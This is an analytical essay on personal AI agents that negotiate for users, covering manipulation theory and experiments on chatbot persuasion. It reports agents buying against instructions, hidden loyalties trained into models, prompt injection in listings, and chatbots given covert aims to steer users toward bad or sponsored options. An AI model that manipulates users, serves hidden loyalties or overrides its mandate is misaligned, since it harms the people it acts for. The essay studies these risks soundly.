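# Personal AI agents that negotiate for people, and the manipulation of people who deal directly

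## What a personal agent does in a deal, and what manipulation means

A personal AI agent is a program that deals with other people, firms or programs on behalf of one user. It can look for a product, write to sellers, negotiate the price and pay. Companies already sell early versions. Some writers propose that people should deal with strangers online mainly through their own agents, partly because AI systems are becoming good at persuading and manipulating anyone who answers them directly.

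Someone who buys a second-hand folding bicycle unaided scrolls through listings, writes to a few sellers, asks about the tyres, makes an offer, raises it after a reply, agrees to the deal, pays, and collects the bicycle. This is direct exchange, in which the buyer reads and answers the seller's messages without an intermediary, so every word the seller chooses reaches the person deciding.

In December 2025, an agent made a deal for a used bicycle in a week-long market that the AI company Anthropic had set up among 69 of its employees. The belongings for sale were real, and agents running on Anthropic's model Claude did all the dealing. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude first interviewed each employee for under ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The answers became the agent's instructions. One employee,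 Rowan, wanted a bike, and asked that the agent talk like a cowboy down on his luck, which it did. The agent posted a notice, and a colleague's agent offered a ten-year-old folding bike in need of some care for around $75. Rowan's agent brought up the tyres and the latch and offered $55. The other agent suggested $65, and they agreed on that price.

The agents never went back to their users, including Rowan, for approval. Anthropic says this is not how agents should work in the real world. The market was run four times, but only one run counted. Afterwards, the employees saw what their agents had bought and sold, met to hand over the goods from that run, and received a gift card adjusted for their trades.

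So the agent goes through the same steps as an unaided buyer, but it also has to learn what the user wants beforehand and report back afterward. Either added step can go wrong. One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economic analysis of AI agents in markets by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, gives two causes of such failures: people cannot put all their preferences into words, and the agent may misread the ones they do state. These problems are worse in some trades than in others. A house seller mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, which is easy to state, while a buyer cares about the commute, the schools, the layout, the age of the building and dozens of other things.

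LaMontagne's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* describes a shopper whose agent compares insurance policies, negotiates with the providers and buys one. The shopper saves hours and likes the price, but she can't tell whether it was the best offer or whether the agent had a reason to favour a sponsored one.

### Principals, mandates, advisers and delegates

The terms used here come from the law and economics of human agents, such as brokers. The principal is the person or firm the agent acts for. The counterparty is the other side of the deal, which may be a person, a firm or another agent. The mandate is what the principal has authorised the agent to do, including limits on what it may spend and disclose.

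A language model by itself only turns text into more text. It becomes an agent when software around it supplies standing instructions, keeps a memory between steps, and carries out some of the model's outputs as actions, using tools such as a messaging account or a payment card. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tests fairly simple negotiating agents. On each turn, the model writes a message and picks an action from a short list, which includes proposing terms, accepting, rejecting, sharing a document, asking the user and ending the talks.

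How much the agent decides is a separate choice. An adviser recommends a step and leaves the decision to the user, while a delegate acts and commits its user without asking at each step. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, used the same model in both roles in a bargaining game, and added a "coach" that only comments on offers a person has drafted. The instructions for an adviser and a delegate can differ by only a few words. In the shopping tests of *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026), the delegate is told that the user has handed over the purchase, wants it completed, and does not want interruptions unless they are truly necessary. The adviser's instructions leave out the handover.

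Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find a shirt under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it anyway, whereas an ordinary chatbot would have suggested a shirt and waited. When the user disputes the charge, the retailer's records show an order from her account, the agent company's records show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service's records show the charge. All three are accurate, but nothing links them. Payment systems have so far relied on the assumption that a human clicked "buy". AP2, Google's protocol for payments by agents, replaces that assumption with records: a mandate for what the agent is buying, a linked mandate for the payment, and receipts for both that can serve as evidence in a dispute.

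Records of that kind show what the user authorised, but not necessarily what the user meant. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, gives the example of a family holiday with a budget of $5,000. The agent buys nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend, picks a hotel 40 minutes from the sea, and accepts new terms from the airline's agent that no longer include checked bags. It had authority for every payment. Wagman wants mandates to state the user's priorities as well as limits, and when the agent must check with the user, such as before it pays for anything nonrefundable. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) reports on an open standard with a similar aim, which records the terms an agent accepts and halts riskier choices until a person approves them.

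Even when a user gives a careful mandate, the agent has to translate it into working goals. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) treats this translation as one of the first places where delegation can fail, because any mistake there affects everything the agent does later.

A mandate can be quite exact, at least about price. Liu's agents work with two thresholds. They may accept anything better than the first on their own, must ask about anything between the two, and must refuse anything beyond the second, whatever the counterparty tells them. A bicycle buyer might let her agent settle alone up to $80, have it ask her between $80 and $100, and rule out anything above that.

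### Forty dollars to divide

The $100 in that mandate is the buyer's reservation price, the most she would pay. Suppose the seller's reservation price, the least he would accept, is $60. Any price in between leaves both of them better off than no deal. The deal creates a total gain, called the surplus, of $100 − $60 = $40, and the price determines how they split it.

| Price | Buyer's gain (100 − price) | Seller's gain (price − 60) |
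|---|---|---|
| $70 | $30 | $10 |
| $90 | $10 | $30 |
| $110 | −$10 | $50 |

A buyer who knows what the bike is worth to her would not agree to the price in the last row. But suppose a skilled seller convinces her that it is worth $120 to her. If she pays $110, she thinks she has gained $10, but she has lost $10 because the bike is worth only $100 to her. The two gains still add up to $40, with the seller gaining $50, which is the entire surplus plus the $10 she lost.

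An agent that keeps to the $100 limit refuses the seller's price of $110. It only has to compare two numbers, so it doesn't need to understand the seller's technique. But a limit that is too high won't protect the buyer. If the agent has to estimate the limit from a vague instruction or from what similar bikes seem to sell for, a seller who can push the estimate up to $120 will still get his $110. So will a seller whose advertising had already led the buyer to enter $120 herself.

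A limit also doesn't stop the buyer from overpaying below it. If the seller moves her from $70 to $90, she loses $20, but with a limit of $100 she still comes away $10 ahead and possibly pleased. To get her a better price, the agent has to bargain well, which includes keeping the limit secret. Liu measured the effect of secrecy by scoring each deal as (v − r) / (v* − r), where v is what the deal is worth to the principal, r is the worst the principal would accept, and v* is the best a faithful agent could have got. A deal exactly at the limit scores 0 and the best attainable deal scores 1. If $60 is the best attainable price for the bike, buying it at $70 scores 30/40, or 0.75. A simple rule-following agent averaged 0.70. When Liu added a sentence stating the limit to its messages, the score fell to 0.00, because his scripted counterparty then offered exactly that amount and did not change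 its offer.

That counterparty is harsher than most. Liu notes that language models in the same role often fail to exploit a limit they have learned, and the bicycle deal at Anthropic looks like an example. Rowan's agent said in its first post that it could spend up to $100, and it still got the bike for $65.

### What the seller did to get to $120

He may have done nothing wrong. Suppose he shows her a receipt for new gears she didn't know about. Then the bike is worth $120 to her, and an agent that won't go above $100 loses her the $10 she would have gained by buying at $110. Showing her the receipt is rational persuasion, which *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes as influence through relevant facts and sound reasons that succeeds only if the evidence stands up to the person's own scrutiny. A fixed limit stops the agent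 from acting on good reasons as well as bad ones, which is an argument for letting it come back and ask her.

If the receipt is forged, the seller has deceived her by deliberately causing a false belief. Coercion changes her options instead, as when he holds her deposit and threatens to keep it unless she pays $110. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) makes the same distinctions for agents that deal with other agents, and defines coercion in terms of threatening and imposing costs.

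Manipulation is harder to define. It usually means influencing someone by exploiting weaknesses in their judgement rather than by giving them reasons. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) adds that it is often covert, and Akbulut and colleagues count deception as a special case of it. Philosophers have proposed fuller definitions but have not agreed on one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, last substantively revised in March 2026) sorts their proposals into several families.

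One family of definitions equates manipulation with hidden influence. That fits subliminal cues and clever framing, but people also call nagging and guilt trips manipulative, and those are hard to miss. A second family treats manipulation as trickery, in which the manipulator puts someone in a faulty state of mind: a false belief, an emotion that doesn't suit the situation, or attention fixed on the wrong thing. This also leaves out nagging. A third treats manipulation as pressure that stops short of coercion, which covers nagging but leaves out tricks. In 1978 Joel Rudinow combined trickery and pressure, defining manipulation as deception or playing on a supposed weakness. More recently, Shlomo Cohen has argued that no definition will work, because cases only resemble the clear examples to varying degrees.

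It is easy to construct a case in which these accounts lead to different conclusions. The buyer is hesitating over $110 and has begun to say goodbye. The seller mentions that a cyclist died near her home in the spring when the brakes on a cheap bike failed. The story is true, and his bike does have good brakes, but he saved the story until she started to leave.

On the hidden-influence view, he is probably not manipulating her, unless his reason for the timing counts as hidden. On the trickery view, it depends on the other bikes at $80. If they have bad brakes, he has drawn her attention to a real reason, though he chose the moment cynically. If they all brake just as well, her fear is out of proportion to the choice, and he has manipulated her even though what he said is true. Ordinary usage doesn't settle the question. The encyclopedia lists heightening someone's fear about one aspect of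 a choice among the tactics that people could reasonably call manipulation, but graphic warnings about smoking do not seem obviously manipulative, even when they tell smokers nothing new.

For bargaining, the trickery view is probably the most useful of these because it suggests a test. If the buyer would still pay $110 after sleeping on it and comparing the brakes, the seller gave her a reason; if not, he was exploiting her hurry. The view doesn't cover a seller who wears people down with forty messages a day, so a working definition also needs Rudinow's "weakness".

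The seller may also be a program, which makes it unclear whose intention matters. Software might try a thousand sales messages and keep the ones that close deals. If the story of the dead cyclist is among them, nobody decided to frighten anyone. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) found that possible definitions involve incentives, intent, covertness and harm, with no consensus on how to combine them, and warned that AI systems might learn to manipulate people without their designers intending it. Some philosophers reply that manipulation requires intent, so such software can at most do something similar. Michael Klenk argues that an influence is manipulative when whoever or whatever exerts it does so without regard for whether the method shows the target any real reasons. That fits the buyer's position better, since she loses $10 whether or not anyone intended to manipulate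 her.

She can also gain from a deal and still have reason to complain. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm, which manipulation always causes because it subverts a person's reasoning, from outcome harm, which occurs only if the manipulation succeeds and the person then believes or does something against their interest. A buyer whom the seller frightens into paying $70 has suffered process harm but gained $30. Process harm can't be detected from prices alone, so in their experiments on people Akbulut and colleagues count a model's manipulative moves separately from changes in what participants believe and do.

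## The argument for dealing with strangers through a trusted agent

A seller can't frighten a buyer who never reads his messages. That is the simplest reason to send an agent to deal with strangers. The fuller argument runs roughly like this:

1. AI counterparties will out-persuade most people.
2. People cannot reliably notice when this happens.
3. Developers can make an agent harder to manipulate than its user.
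4. Developers can make the agent loyal to its user.
5. So people do better behind an agent.

The first three premises are empirical, and experiments could disprove any of them. The fourth is only partly empirical. A tester can check whether an agent favours a sponsor's bicycles, but someone first has to decide what serving the user means. The conclusion also doesn't follow from the four premises alone, because an agent could be loyal and resist every trick but still leave its user worse off than the tricks would have, by misunderstanding what she wanted or passing over a bicycle she would have loved on sight.

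### How well the premises hold up

Lachman (2026) argues for the first premise by comparing a chatbot with a used-car salesman, whose motive is obvious and whose customers can walk away. A chatbot can fit its pitch to one person's fears and vanities, drawing on their posts, their photos and hundreds of past conversations about health, money and relationships. But the company that runs the buyer's assistant has access to those conversations and a stranger selling a bicycle doesn't, so this is more a reason to worry about the company than about the stranger.

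*Take precautionary measures against superhuman AI persuasion*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the case that the longer people argue with a skilled talker, the more influence that talker gains over them. This argument doesn't depend on personal data. The writer's grandparents had announced in advance that they would not buy a timeshare, but they bought one after accepting a free holiday in return for a few hours alone with a salesman. The post advises using chatbots as little as possible. The salesman was human, so the story can't show that AI is any more persuasive, but it does show that people may abandon a firm plan after a few hours with a salesman, which is a reason to avoid such conversations.

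People seem to be poor judges of what has persuaded them. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reports that when an agent argues for a particular outcome, personalising the agent can change people's decisions without changing how they rate it. It also cites an earlier experiment in which people rated the models that shared their opinions as the most persuasive, although those models changed opinions the least. Noticing manipulation may also matter less than the argument assumes. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* points out that one user may recognise manipulation and follow the advice anyway, while another never notices it and keeps to her own judgement. If so, warnings alone will protect some people badly, which strengthens the case for keeping manipulative messages away from them.

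The third premise compares agents with people, so examples of agents falling for tricks don't refute it, because people fall for tricks too. An agent doesn't get tired or feel embarrassed about walking away, and its developers can test it on thousands of attempted cons before anyone relies on it. But a language model acts on text, and the seller writes some of that text. A fair test would have the same seller try the same tricks on people and on their agents.

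The premise that the agent will be loyal looks like the weakest, even to people who want loyal agents. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, concede that ensuring loyalty is far from a solved problem. The research organisation Forethought, in *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, distinguishes pleasing a user now from serving her best interests, and considers the second an unsolved problem, though it thinks present systems are good enough for many purposes. Disloyalty can also be deliberate. According to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, researchers can already train hidden loyalties into open-weight models so that auditors who see only the outputs miss them.

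### From Kasbah to "AI loyalty"

The idea is older than language models. In 1996 Anthony Chavez and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab presented Kasbah, an online marketplace in which software agents bought and sold goods for their users. A seller gave the agent an asking price, a lowest acceptable price and a deadline, and chose how quickly the price should drop. The agents exchanged only bids and yes-or-no answers, so nobody could talk them into anything or show them useful evidence, such as a receipt for new gears.

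Ten years later the writer Doc Searls started a project at Harvard on what he called vendor relationship management. The name reverses "customer relationship management", the software that companies use to keep track of buyers. Searls wanted customers to have their own tools for holding their data, setting terms for companies, and announcing what they wanted so that sellers would come to them.

In *AI loyalty* (2020), Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues discuss Siri and Alexa, which are presented as working for the user's convenience but also collect data and steer purchases for the companies behind them. They call a system loyal to the degree that its design minimises conflicts of interest, discloses those that remain, and puts the user's interests first. They model this loyalty on that of a doctor or lawyer, though they think software could be more loyal than either because it has no salary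 or pride to protect.

They don't think disclosure is enough, because companies would either bury the conflicts in terms of use that nobody reads or announce them so often that people click past, as they do with privacy notices. They look instead at how the assistant's maker earns its money. The maker has a reason to steer people if its revenue depends on what the assistant does, as with a commission on each bicycle sold, but not if it depends only on people using the assistant, through a subscription or the price of a phone. They doubt that competition alone would push makers toward the second kind of revenue, because consumers have so often preferred whatever is fast, easy or free.

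Aguirre and colleagues also discuss the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of an assistant that is too loyal. A man has booked dinner with a visiting secretary-general on the same night as his twentieth anniversary dinner with his wife, so his assistant delays the secretary-general's plane. They reply that a truly loyal assistant would reflect its user's values, including his consideration for others. They admit that this does not solve the problem when the user is inconsiderate.

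### Krier's advocates

Like the economic analysis by Shahidi and colleagues, more recent proposals often start from the cost of making deals and address manipulation later or not at all. The fullest is *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), an essay Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, wrote in a personal capacity. The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining were cheap and easy, a polluter and a neighbour could strike a private deal that left both better off than a ban or unlimited pollution would. Such deals are rare because finding the other party, agreeing terms and enforcing them usually costs more than the deal is worth.

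Krier thinks AI agents could remove most of that cost. Each person would have an "advocate" that learns their preferences in detail, such as that loud music is fine on Saturday but not on Sunday, or that sharing a car is fine if it adds less than ten minutes. His first example is a delivery truck approaching a street where a child has asthma. The family's agent prices the diesel fumes, and the truck's agent compares the total price of using the street with the cost of a detour. If the detour costs $3, the truck's agent pays to use the street when the households ask for $2 between them, and chooses the detour when they ask for $5. When a neighbour in labour needs the road, everyone's agents drop the price to nothing, or even pay to clear the way.

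In a less comfortable example, a health insurer's agent looks at what a customer eats and offers her a lower premium if her agent will discourage sugary purchases. A drinks company's agent then offers her a discount on something healthier. She has consented, but her own agent is now influencing her because an insurer paid for it. A reader at the Cosmos Institute, which published the essay, also objected that the example assumes data sharing that doesn't happen today, and asked readers to imagine the insurer looking through their diet and exercise records.

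Krier proposes a bargaining club to deal with people who hold out for absurd sums. When a developer wants to put up an ugly building, each homeowner privately enters the least they would accept, and software turns the entries into one take-it-or-leave-it offer at a common price. Krier says that padding your number can't raise your payment and might make the deal fail. This is true for most owners, but not for the one whose number sets the price. Suppose three owners would accept $10,000, $20,000 and $30,000, the common price is the highest of these, and the developer would pay up to $130,000 in all. If the third owner enters $40,000, the total is $120,000, the deal goes through, and she gains $10,000 by lying. If she enters $45,000, the total is $135,000 and the deal fails. Forethought, which sketches a similar system with a neutral mediator, acknowledges that impossibility theorems imply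 some misrepresentation will be worthwhile unless the parties give up many good deals. Krier would also charge owners a recurring fee in proportion to the price they claim, which discourages padding but also penalises an owner who honestly places a high value on her view.

Krier acknowledges that Coasean bargaining has limits. Agents can't decide whether people start with a right to make noise or a right to quiet, and the answer affects who ends up richer. It can also affect the outcome of the bargaining. A poor farmer may sell pollution rights cheaply because he needs cash now, and people generally demand far more to give up a right than they would pay to get it. Krier leaves the choice of starting rights to existing law and democratic politics, and wants some community decisions made by equal votes rather than by willingness to pay.

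Bargaining also needs a state to enforce agreements. If the trucking company agrees to the fee and then doesn't pay, the residents need a court. But no court stands above the state, so those who hold political power can't credibly promise not to abuse it later. Krier hopes that public prices and automated audits would discourage abuse, but they wouldn't solve the problem. Bargaining also won't stop someone who plans to release a pathogen, because that person doesn't want a deal. For catastrophic risks like this, Krier wants prohibition and enforcement by the state.

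### ARIA's Scaling Trust

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, is funding work towards a similar vision. Its programme thesis, *Scaling Trust* (2026), uses Krier's pollution fee as an example and describes how agents could act as "faithful representatives" that find partners, negotiate and check that others keep their word. To do this, agents need to match their users' preferences, be capable enough, and coordinate safely with agents that have other goals. ARIA leaves the first two to industry and funds the third, because it thinks work on coordination can begin even with "stupid" and "misaligned" agents.

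It divides the agent's work into four steps. The agent turns its user's vague wishes into an explicit policy, such as never revealing her limit or her home address. It negotiates with the other agent until they reach a policy both can accept. It picks or designs a procedure that enforces this policy. Then it reports to her in a form she can inspect and verify.

The procedures would rely on cryptography and secure hardware, and some would allow deals that people can't make on their own. A patient could prove one fact from her health record to a researcher without sharing the rest of it. A lender's agent could read an applicant's financial history and then prove it had deleted it, whereas a human loan officer can't prove he has forgotten it. Related methods let two agents find out whether the buyer's limit is above the seller's without revealing either limit.

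To test this, ARIA is setting up an Arena with a prize pool of several million pounds. Agents score points for completing tasks and for keeping to their security policies, and some teams enter only to make other agents break theirs. The programme has nearly £50 million, and ARIA plans a physical site in the UK where agents will run small organisations and sell real products. The attacking teams should produce useful evidence on how well agents resist manipulation, but comparing agents with people would require people to face the same attacks.

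The thesis is weaker on loyalty. Cryptography can prove that an agent followed a procedure, but an agent that has misread its user can follow the procedure correctly and still buy the wrong thing. ARIA also warns that, under its plan, agents that understand cryptography might collude against people, and early versions might leak what their users tell them. It leaves open whether highly capable AI should only ever advise, as some safety researchers argue.

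### Filtering, advising and dealing alone

An agent standing between a buyer and a seller could filter what reaches the buyer, advise her while she deals, or deal for her. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* says that the developer, the company deploying the agent, or the user may decide how far it acts unsupervised. Each arrangement leaves different people able to influence the buyer.

| Arrangement | What the buyer reads | What a manipulative seller can still do | What a disloyal agent can still do |
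|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | The messages that pass | Write messages that pass and still frighten her | Hide good offers |
| Adviser | Everything, plus the agent's comments | Work on her directly, or mislead the adviser | Slant its comments |
| Delegate | The agent's report | Mislead the agent, or feed it claims that it repeats | Take a poor deal and call it the best available |

A filter can remove scams and false claims. It has more trouble with the true story of the cyclist who died near the buyer's home. The agent would have to judge whether the story is a reason or a trick, and a rule that excludes the story might also exclude the receipt for the gears.

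An adviser leaves that judgement to her. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026) describes a "guardian angel" that monitors someone's mail and chat for signs that they are tired or rushed, and suggests waiting before they do something they may regret. That could be enough for a buyer about to accept $110 at midnight. The weakness is that she stays in the conversation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* warns of a "protective honeypot", an interface whose alerts reassure people that it is safe to keep talking to a manipulator when it would be better to leave.

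With a delegate, she reads one message from a source she trusts instead of forty from the seller. If the agent reports that the seller wouldn't go below $90, she can't tell whether he refused, whether the agent gave up early, or whether somebody paid its maker. The story about the dead cyclist can still reach her if the agent passes it on as a point in the bike's favour. Forethought's negotiating delegate returns with a proposed deal and an analysis of why it would be hard to get more. This is useful from a good agent, but an agent that made little effort would write the same thing. The kind of verifiable log ARIA wants would show whether the seller said $90, but not whether he would have taken $80 from a better negotiator.

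None of the three undoes advertising that reached her before the agent started work.

### Objections and replies

A seller who can't reach the buyer will try to manipulate her agent. He can hide text in a listing that tells any agent reading it to ignore its instructions, an attack called prompt injection, or he can lie about the bike. A trick that works on one copy of an agent will probably work on thousands, while a human con man has to start again with each victim. In *Designing agents to resist prompt injection*, OpenAI accepts that some of these attempts will succeed, and compares the agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will mislead him, so the company limits what he can do. Kapoor and colleagues would add credentials, so that agents could refuse to deal with unknown agents, and clearinghouses that watch transactions for fraud and give victims some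 recourse. Spending limits work well when the worst outcome is overpaying for a bicycle, but they don't protect secrets such as the most the buyer would pay, which an agent can reveal without spending anything.

The maker of the agent is harder to guard against. Someone who deals only through an agent has cut off everyone who might manipulate her except the agent. Kapoor and colleagues observe that today's targeted advertising has a small effect across huge populations and hardly any on most individuals, as its very low click rates show. An agent that knows its user like a close friend could influence her far more, by favouring the products of companies that pay or by showing approval and disapproval of her tastes. She also cannot keep the agent at a distance, because a good assistant needs more intimate access than an email provider or a phone has, as Schneier on Security's *Building Trustworthy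 AI Agents* (2025) argues. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) warns that close personalisation can become a route for manipulation.

Kapoor and colleagues want "agent advocates" that users control, in place of agents that serve a platform. They call for public access to computing power and to models that the platforms don't own, open technical standards, and regulation that stops platforms from shutting rivals out. Pentland, who is developing such tools with Consumer Reports, describes a "loyal agent" in Legal Tech Monitor's *The Power of Choice* (2025). People would own this agent and keep it on their phone or laptop, and it would use their data without sharing it. In 2025, Kapoor and colleagues expected that personal devices wouldn't be able to run a good enough agent for some time. They also admit that a company that starts out on the user's side may change direction later.

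Krier is less worried because he expects competition to solve much of the problem. He argues that switching agents will take almost no effort, so people will soon identify parasitic agents and drop them. Kapoor and colleagues expect switching to get harder than it is now, since a new agent would lack the years of knowledge that made the old one useful. Their prediction seems more likely unless users can take that knowledge with them, which is why they also want data-portability rules to cover agents. Krier's argument also assumes that people can tell when an agent is parasitic, which LaMontagne's insurance shopper could not.

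Richer people may also buy better agents. Aguirre and colleagues worried that loyal assistants would go mainly to those who could pay. Krier proposes vouchers or a basic allowance of computing power, along the lines of public defenders, and remarks that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. Bargaining agents differ from phones because the two sides are dividing a fixed surplus, so a person's agent can get less for them when the other side has a better one. Researchers have begun to measure how much the stronger agent takes. A voucher for a basic agent helps against a seller who has no agent but may not help much against a seller with the best one. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that users could tell their agents to deal only with agents of equal capability, which would work as long as the other side needs the deal too.

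Another concern is what people lose by not dealing for themselves, including skill. Aguirre and colleagues reply that an assistant can explain its decisions and teach its user, so that relying on it doesn't weaken her skills. An assistant could do this, but someone who uses one to save time may not want to be taught.

Talking to a seller is also one of the ways people find out what they want. Knowledge Problem's *Hayek Had One Agent in Mind. Now There Are Millions* describes a household whose agent buys electricity and charges the car overnight. The family wakes to a lower bill and wonders what the agent did and why. People often learn their aims only by seeing an outcome and objecting to it, so the essay proposes that the user review the results, revise her instructions and delegate again. That suits electricity, which a household buys every night, but someone who buys a bicycle once in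 ten years has very few chances to revise her instructions. A buyer who sends an agent to get a folding bike never finds out that she would have chosen a tourer after talking for ten minutes with an owner who had ridden one across France.

The concern that agents will reduce human contact gets the weakest answer. Kapoor and colleagues accept that agents may come to stand between people or replace some of their encounters, and say only that their proposal doesn't aim to solve this. Forethought worries that people will become more selfish if automated deals replace the social habits that now reward them for treating each other well. Using agents only for strangers and routine purchases would avoid much of the loss. However, Krier expects people to start by using them with colleagues and housemates, to settle the office temperature and household chores.

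## Experiments on how far AI can steer people in conversation

The first premise of the argument for agents is that AI counterparts will out-persuade most people, and researchers can test it. They usually give a chatbot a hidden aim and compare its users' choices with those of people who had neutral help, read one-sided material or talked to a human persuader. The answer depends a good deal on which comparison they pick.

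### An assistant with a hidden aim

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 233 people to make choices for an imaginary person. Some participants chose a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medicine or an online clothes shop for a shopper with stated needs and a budget. They had four unbranded options. One suited the shopper. Another showed signs of a scam: a low price, pre-orders only, and few or no reviews. A third exceeded the budget and had more features than the shopper wanted, and the last looked cheap but required a subscription that eventually exceeded the budget too. The other participants chose how the imaginary person should handle an emotional problem, such as a quarrel with a close friend, and the bad options were unhealthy ways of coping.

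Participants rated the options out of ten, talked to an assistant for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again. The researchers counted a harmful shift when someone switched to one of the three bad options. All the assistants ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and had a profile of the participant's personality. The neutral assistant was instructed to help the user. The manipulative assistant had a secret target among the bad options, and under its instructions it would earn 100 points for that option, 50 for another bad one and nothing for the best. A third assistant had the same target plus a list of known manipulation tactics, such as guilt trips and false urgency.

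In the shopping scenarios, the results section reports harmful shifts in 61% of cases with the manipulative assistant and 28% with the neutral one. The abstract gives 62% and 36%, so the gap is between 26 and 33 points. In the emotional scenarios, the figures were 42% and 13%. Rates were no higher when the manipulative assistant had the list of tactics, at 60% in the shopping scenarios and 42% in the emotional ones.

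Few people seem to have noticed the manipulation. The researchers didn't ask about hidden motives, but when invited to comment, 13% of the people who shopped with the plain manipulative assistant mentioned signs of one. Among those whose assistant also had the list of tactics, 29% did, so the tactics may have made the manipulation easier to spot without making it more effective. About 87% of the people who shopped with the plain manipulative assistant found it helpful.

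The participants had nothing at stake, and they couldn't look up reviews because the products didn't exist. The gap between the neutral and manipulative assistants also overstates the harm from manipulation, because the neutral assistant actively helped people. In shopping, people moved to the best option in about 32% of cases with the neutral assistant and 5% with the manipulative one. The experiment compares good advice with bad advice, so it doesn't show how people would have chosen without any advice.

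The manipulator in this experiment posed as the user's own adviser. The result is therefore at least as strong a reason not to trust an agent whose maker has something to sell as it is not to deal directly with strangers.

### Sponsored books

The same applies to the experiment closest to ordinary shopping, though its goods were real. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States each choose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. A random fifth of the books counted as sponsored. Some people used an ordinary search page, and the rest chatted with one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

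| What the reader used | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

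Accuracy here is the share of the books a reader named as promoted that really were. Readers who noticed no bias scored zero. Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time, so chatting alone had little effect, but the instruction to persuade had a very large one. All five models had similar effects.

The models did much of their steering by attaching caveats to the unsponsored books or describing them flatly. They also wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one. They rarely made things up. The two techniques that best predicted that a person would choose a sponsored book both made the alternatives look worse. This is only a correlation, because the models picked their own techniques in each conversation, but it fits the general result that people didn't notice the steering. People can discount praise for one book more easily than they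 can notice that the chatbot has said very little about another.

The chatbot that tried to hide its aim raised the sponsored share about 21 points above chance, half as much as the open persuader did. A seller's bot may therefore have to choose between being more persuasive and staying hidden, at least with these models.

After choosing, readers could keep the book or take $1. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between conditions. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the persuasion created genuine conviction. I think that conclusion is too strong, and that most of these readers didn't care much about the book.

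In a pilot, almost everyone preferred $2 to the book, so readers were choosing among books worth less than $2 to them. The sponsored books were selected at random, so they were probably about as good as the rest. The experiment shows that a chatbot can cheaply move a sale from one seller to another, which matters a great deal to sellers, but not that it can get a buyer to pay $110 for a bicycle worth $100 to her. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and let people choose again, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 points in the persuasion conditions and by 1 point among those who had used the search page.

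A smaller study of 179 people, *LLMAdBench* (Tang and colleagues, 2026), similarly found that participants often failed to recognise personalised advertisements in a chatbot's replies. They sometimes preferred the replies that didn't disclose the advertising.

### Chatbots against one-sided cards

For a tougher comparison, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India either talk to Gemini 3 Pro for at least five turns or read six cards slanted towards the same conclusion. Both groups got one-sided information, so any difference between them comes from the conversation. The researchers gave two versions of the chatbot a covert goal, instructing one not to deceive and the other to use specific manipulative tactics.

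In the finance experiments, people divided an imaginary $1,000 (or the local equivalent) between a steady fund and a risky one, and could then stake a small real bonus on their plan. In the health experiments, they compared two invented supplements and could give up part of a bonus for a trial supply. In the policy experiments, they could donate part of a bonus to a campaign. These percentages show the share of people who switched sides, among those who began on the other side, and the share of all participants who committed money. They are calculated from the participant counts that Akbulut and colleagues published.

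| Outcome | Cards | Covert goal | Covert goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance: switched sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: staked the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Health: switched sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The chatbots changed people's opinions much more than what they did with their money. In finance, the chatbot with only a covert goal raised switching by 27 points but staking by 8, and the differences in donations and supplement trials were not statistically significant. Even the 8-point rise is hard to interpret as manipulation, because people staked money on their own final plan, whichever fund it favoured.

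The chatbot seemed to fail on health partly because the cards worked so well. The health cards carried invented reviews from a focus group, which people may find more convincing than the analysts' opinions on the finance cards. A seller might therefore do as well with a page of fake reviews as with a chatbot. Participants also rated the health chatbot as more repetitive and less knowledgeable, which Akbulut and colleagues think may be due to the model's safety training.

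Instructions to manipulate changed the model's behaviour more than they changed people's decisions. In the policy experiments, the share of replies containing a manipulative move rose from 8.8% to 30.3%, but outcomes did not differ significantly between the two chatbots. People changed their minds less when the chatbot appealed to fear or guilt, and more when it attacked an out-group or tried to cast doubt on other sources. These are also correlations, but the bicycle seller who tells the story about the dead cyclist may be using one of the weaker tactics.

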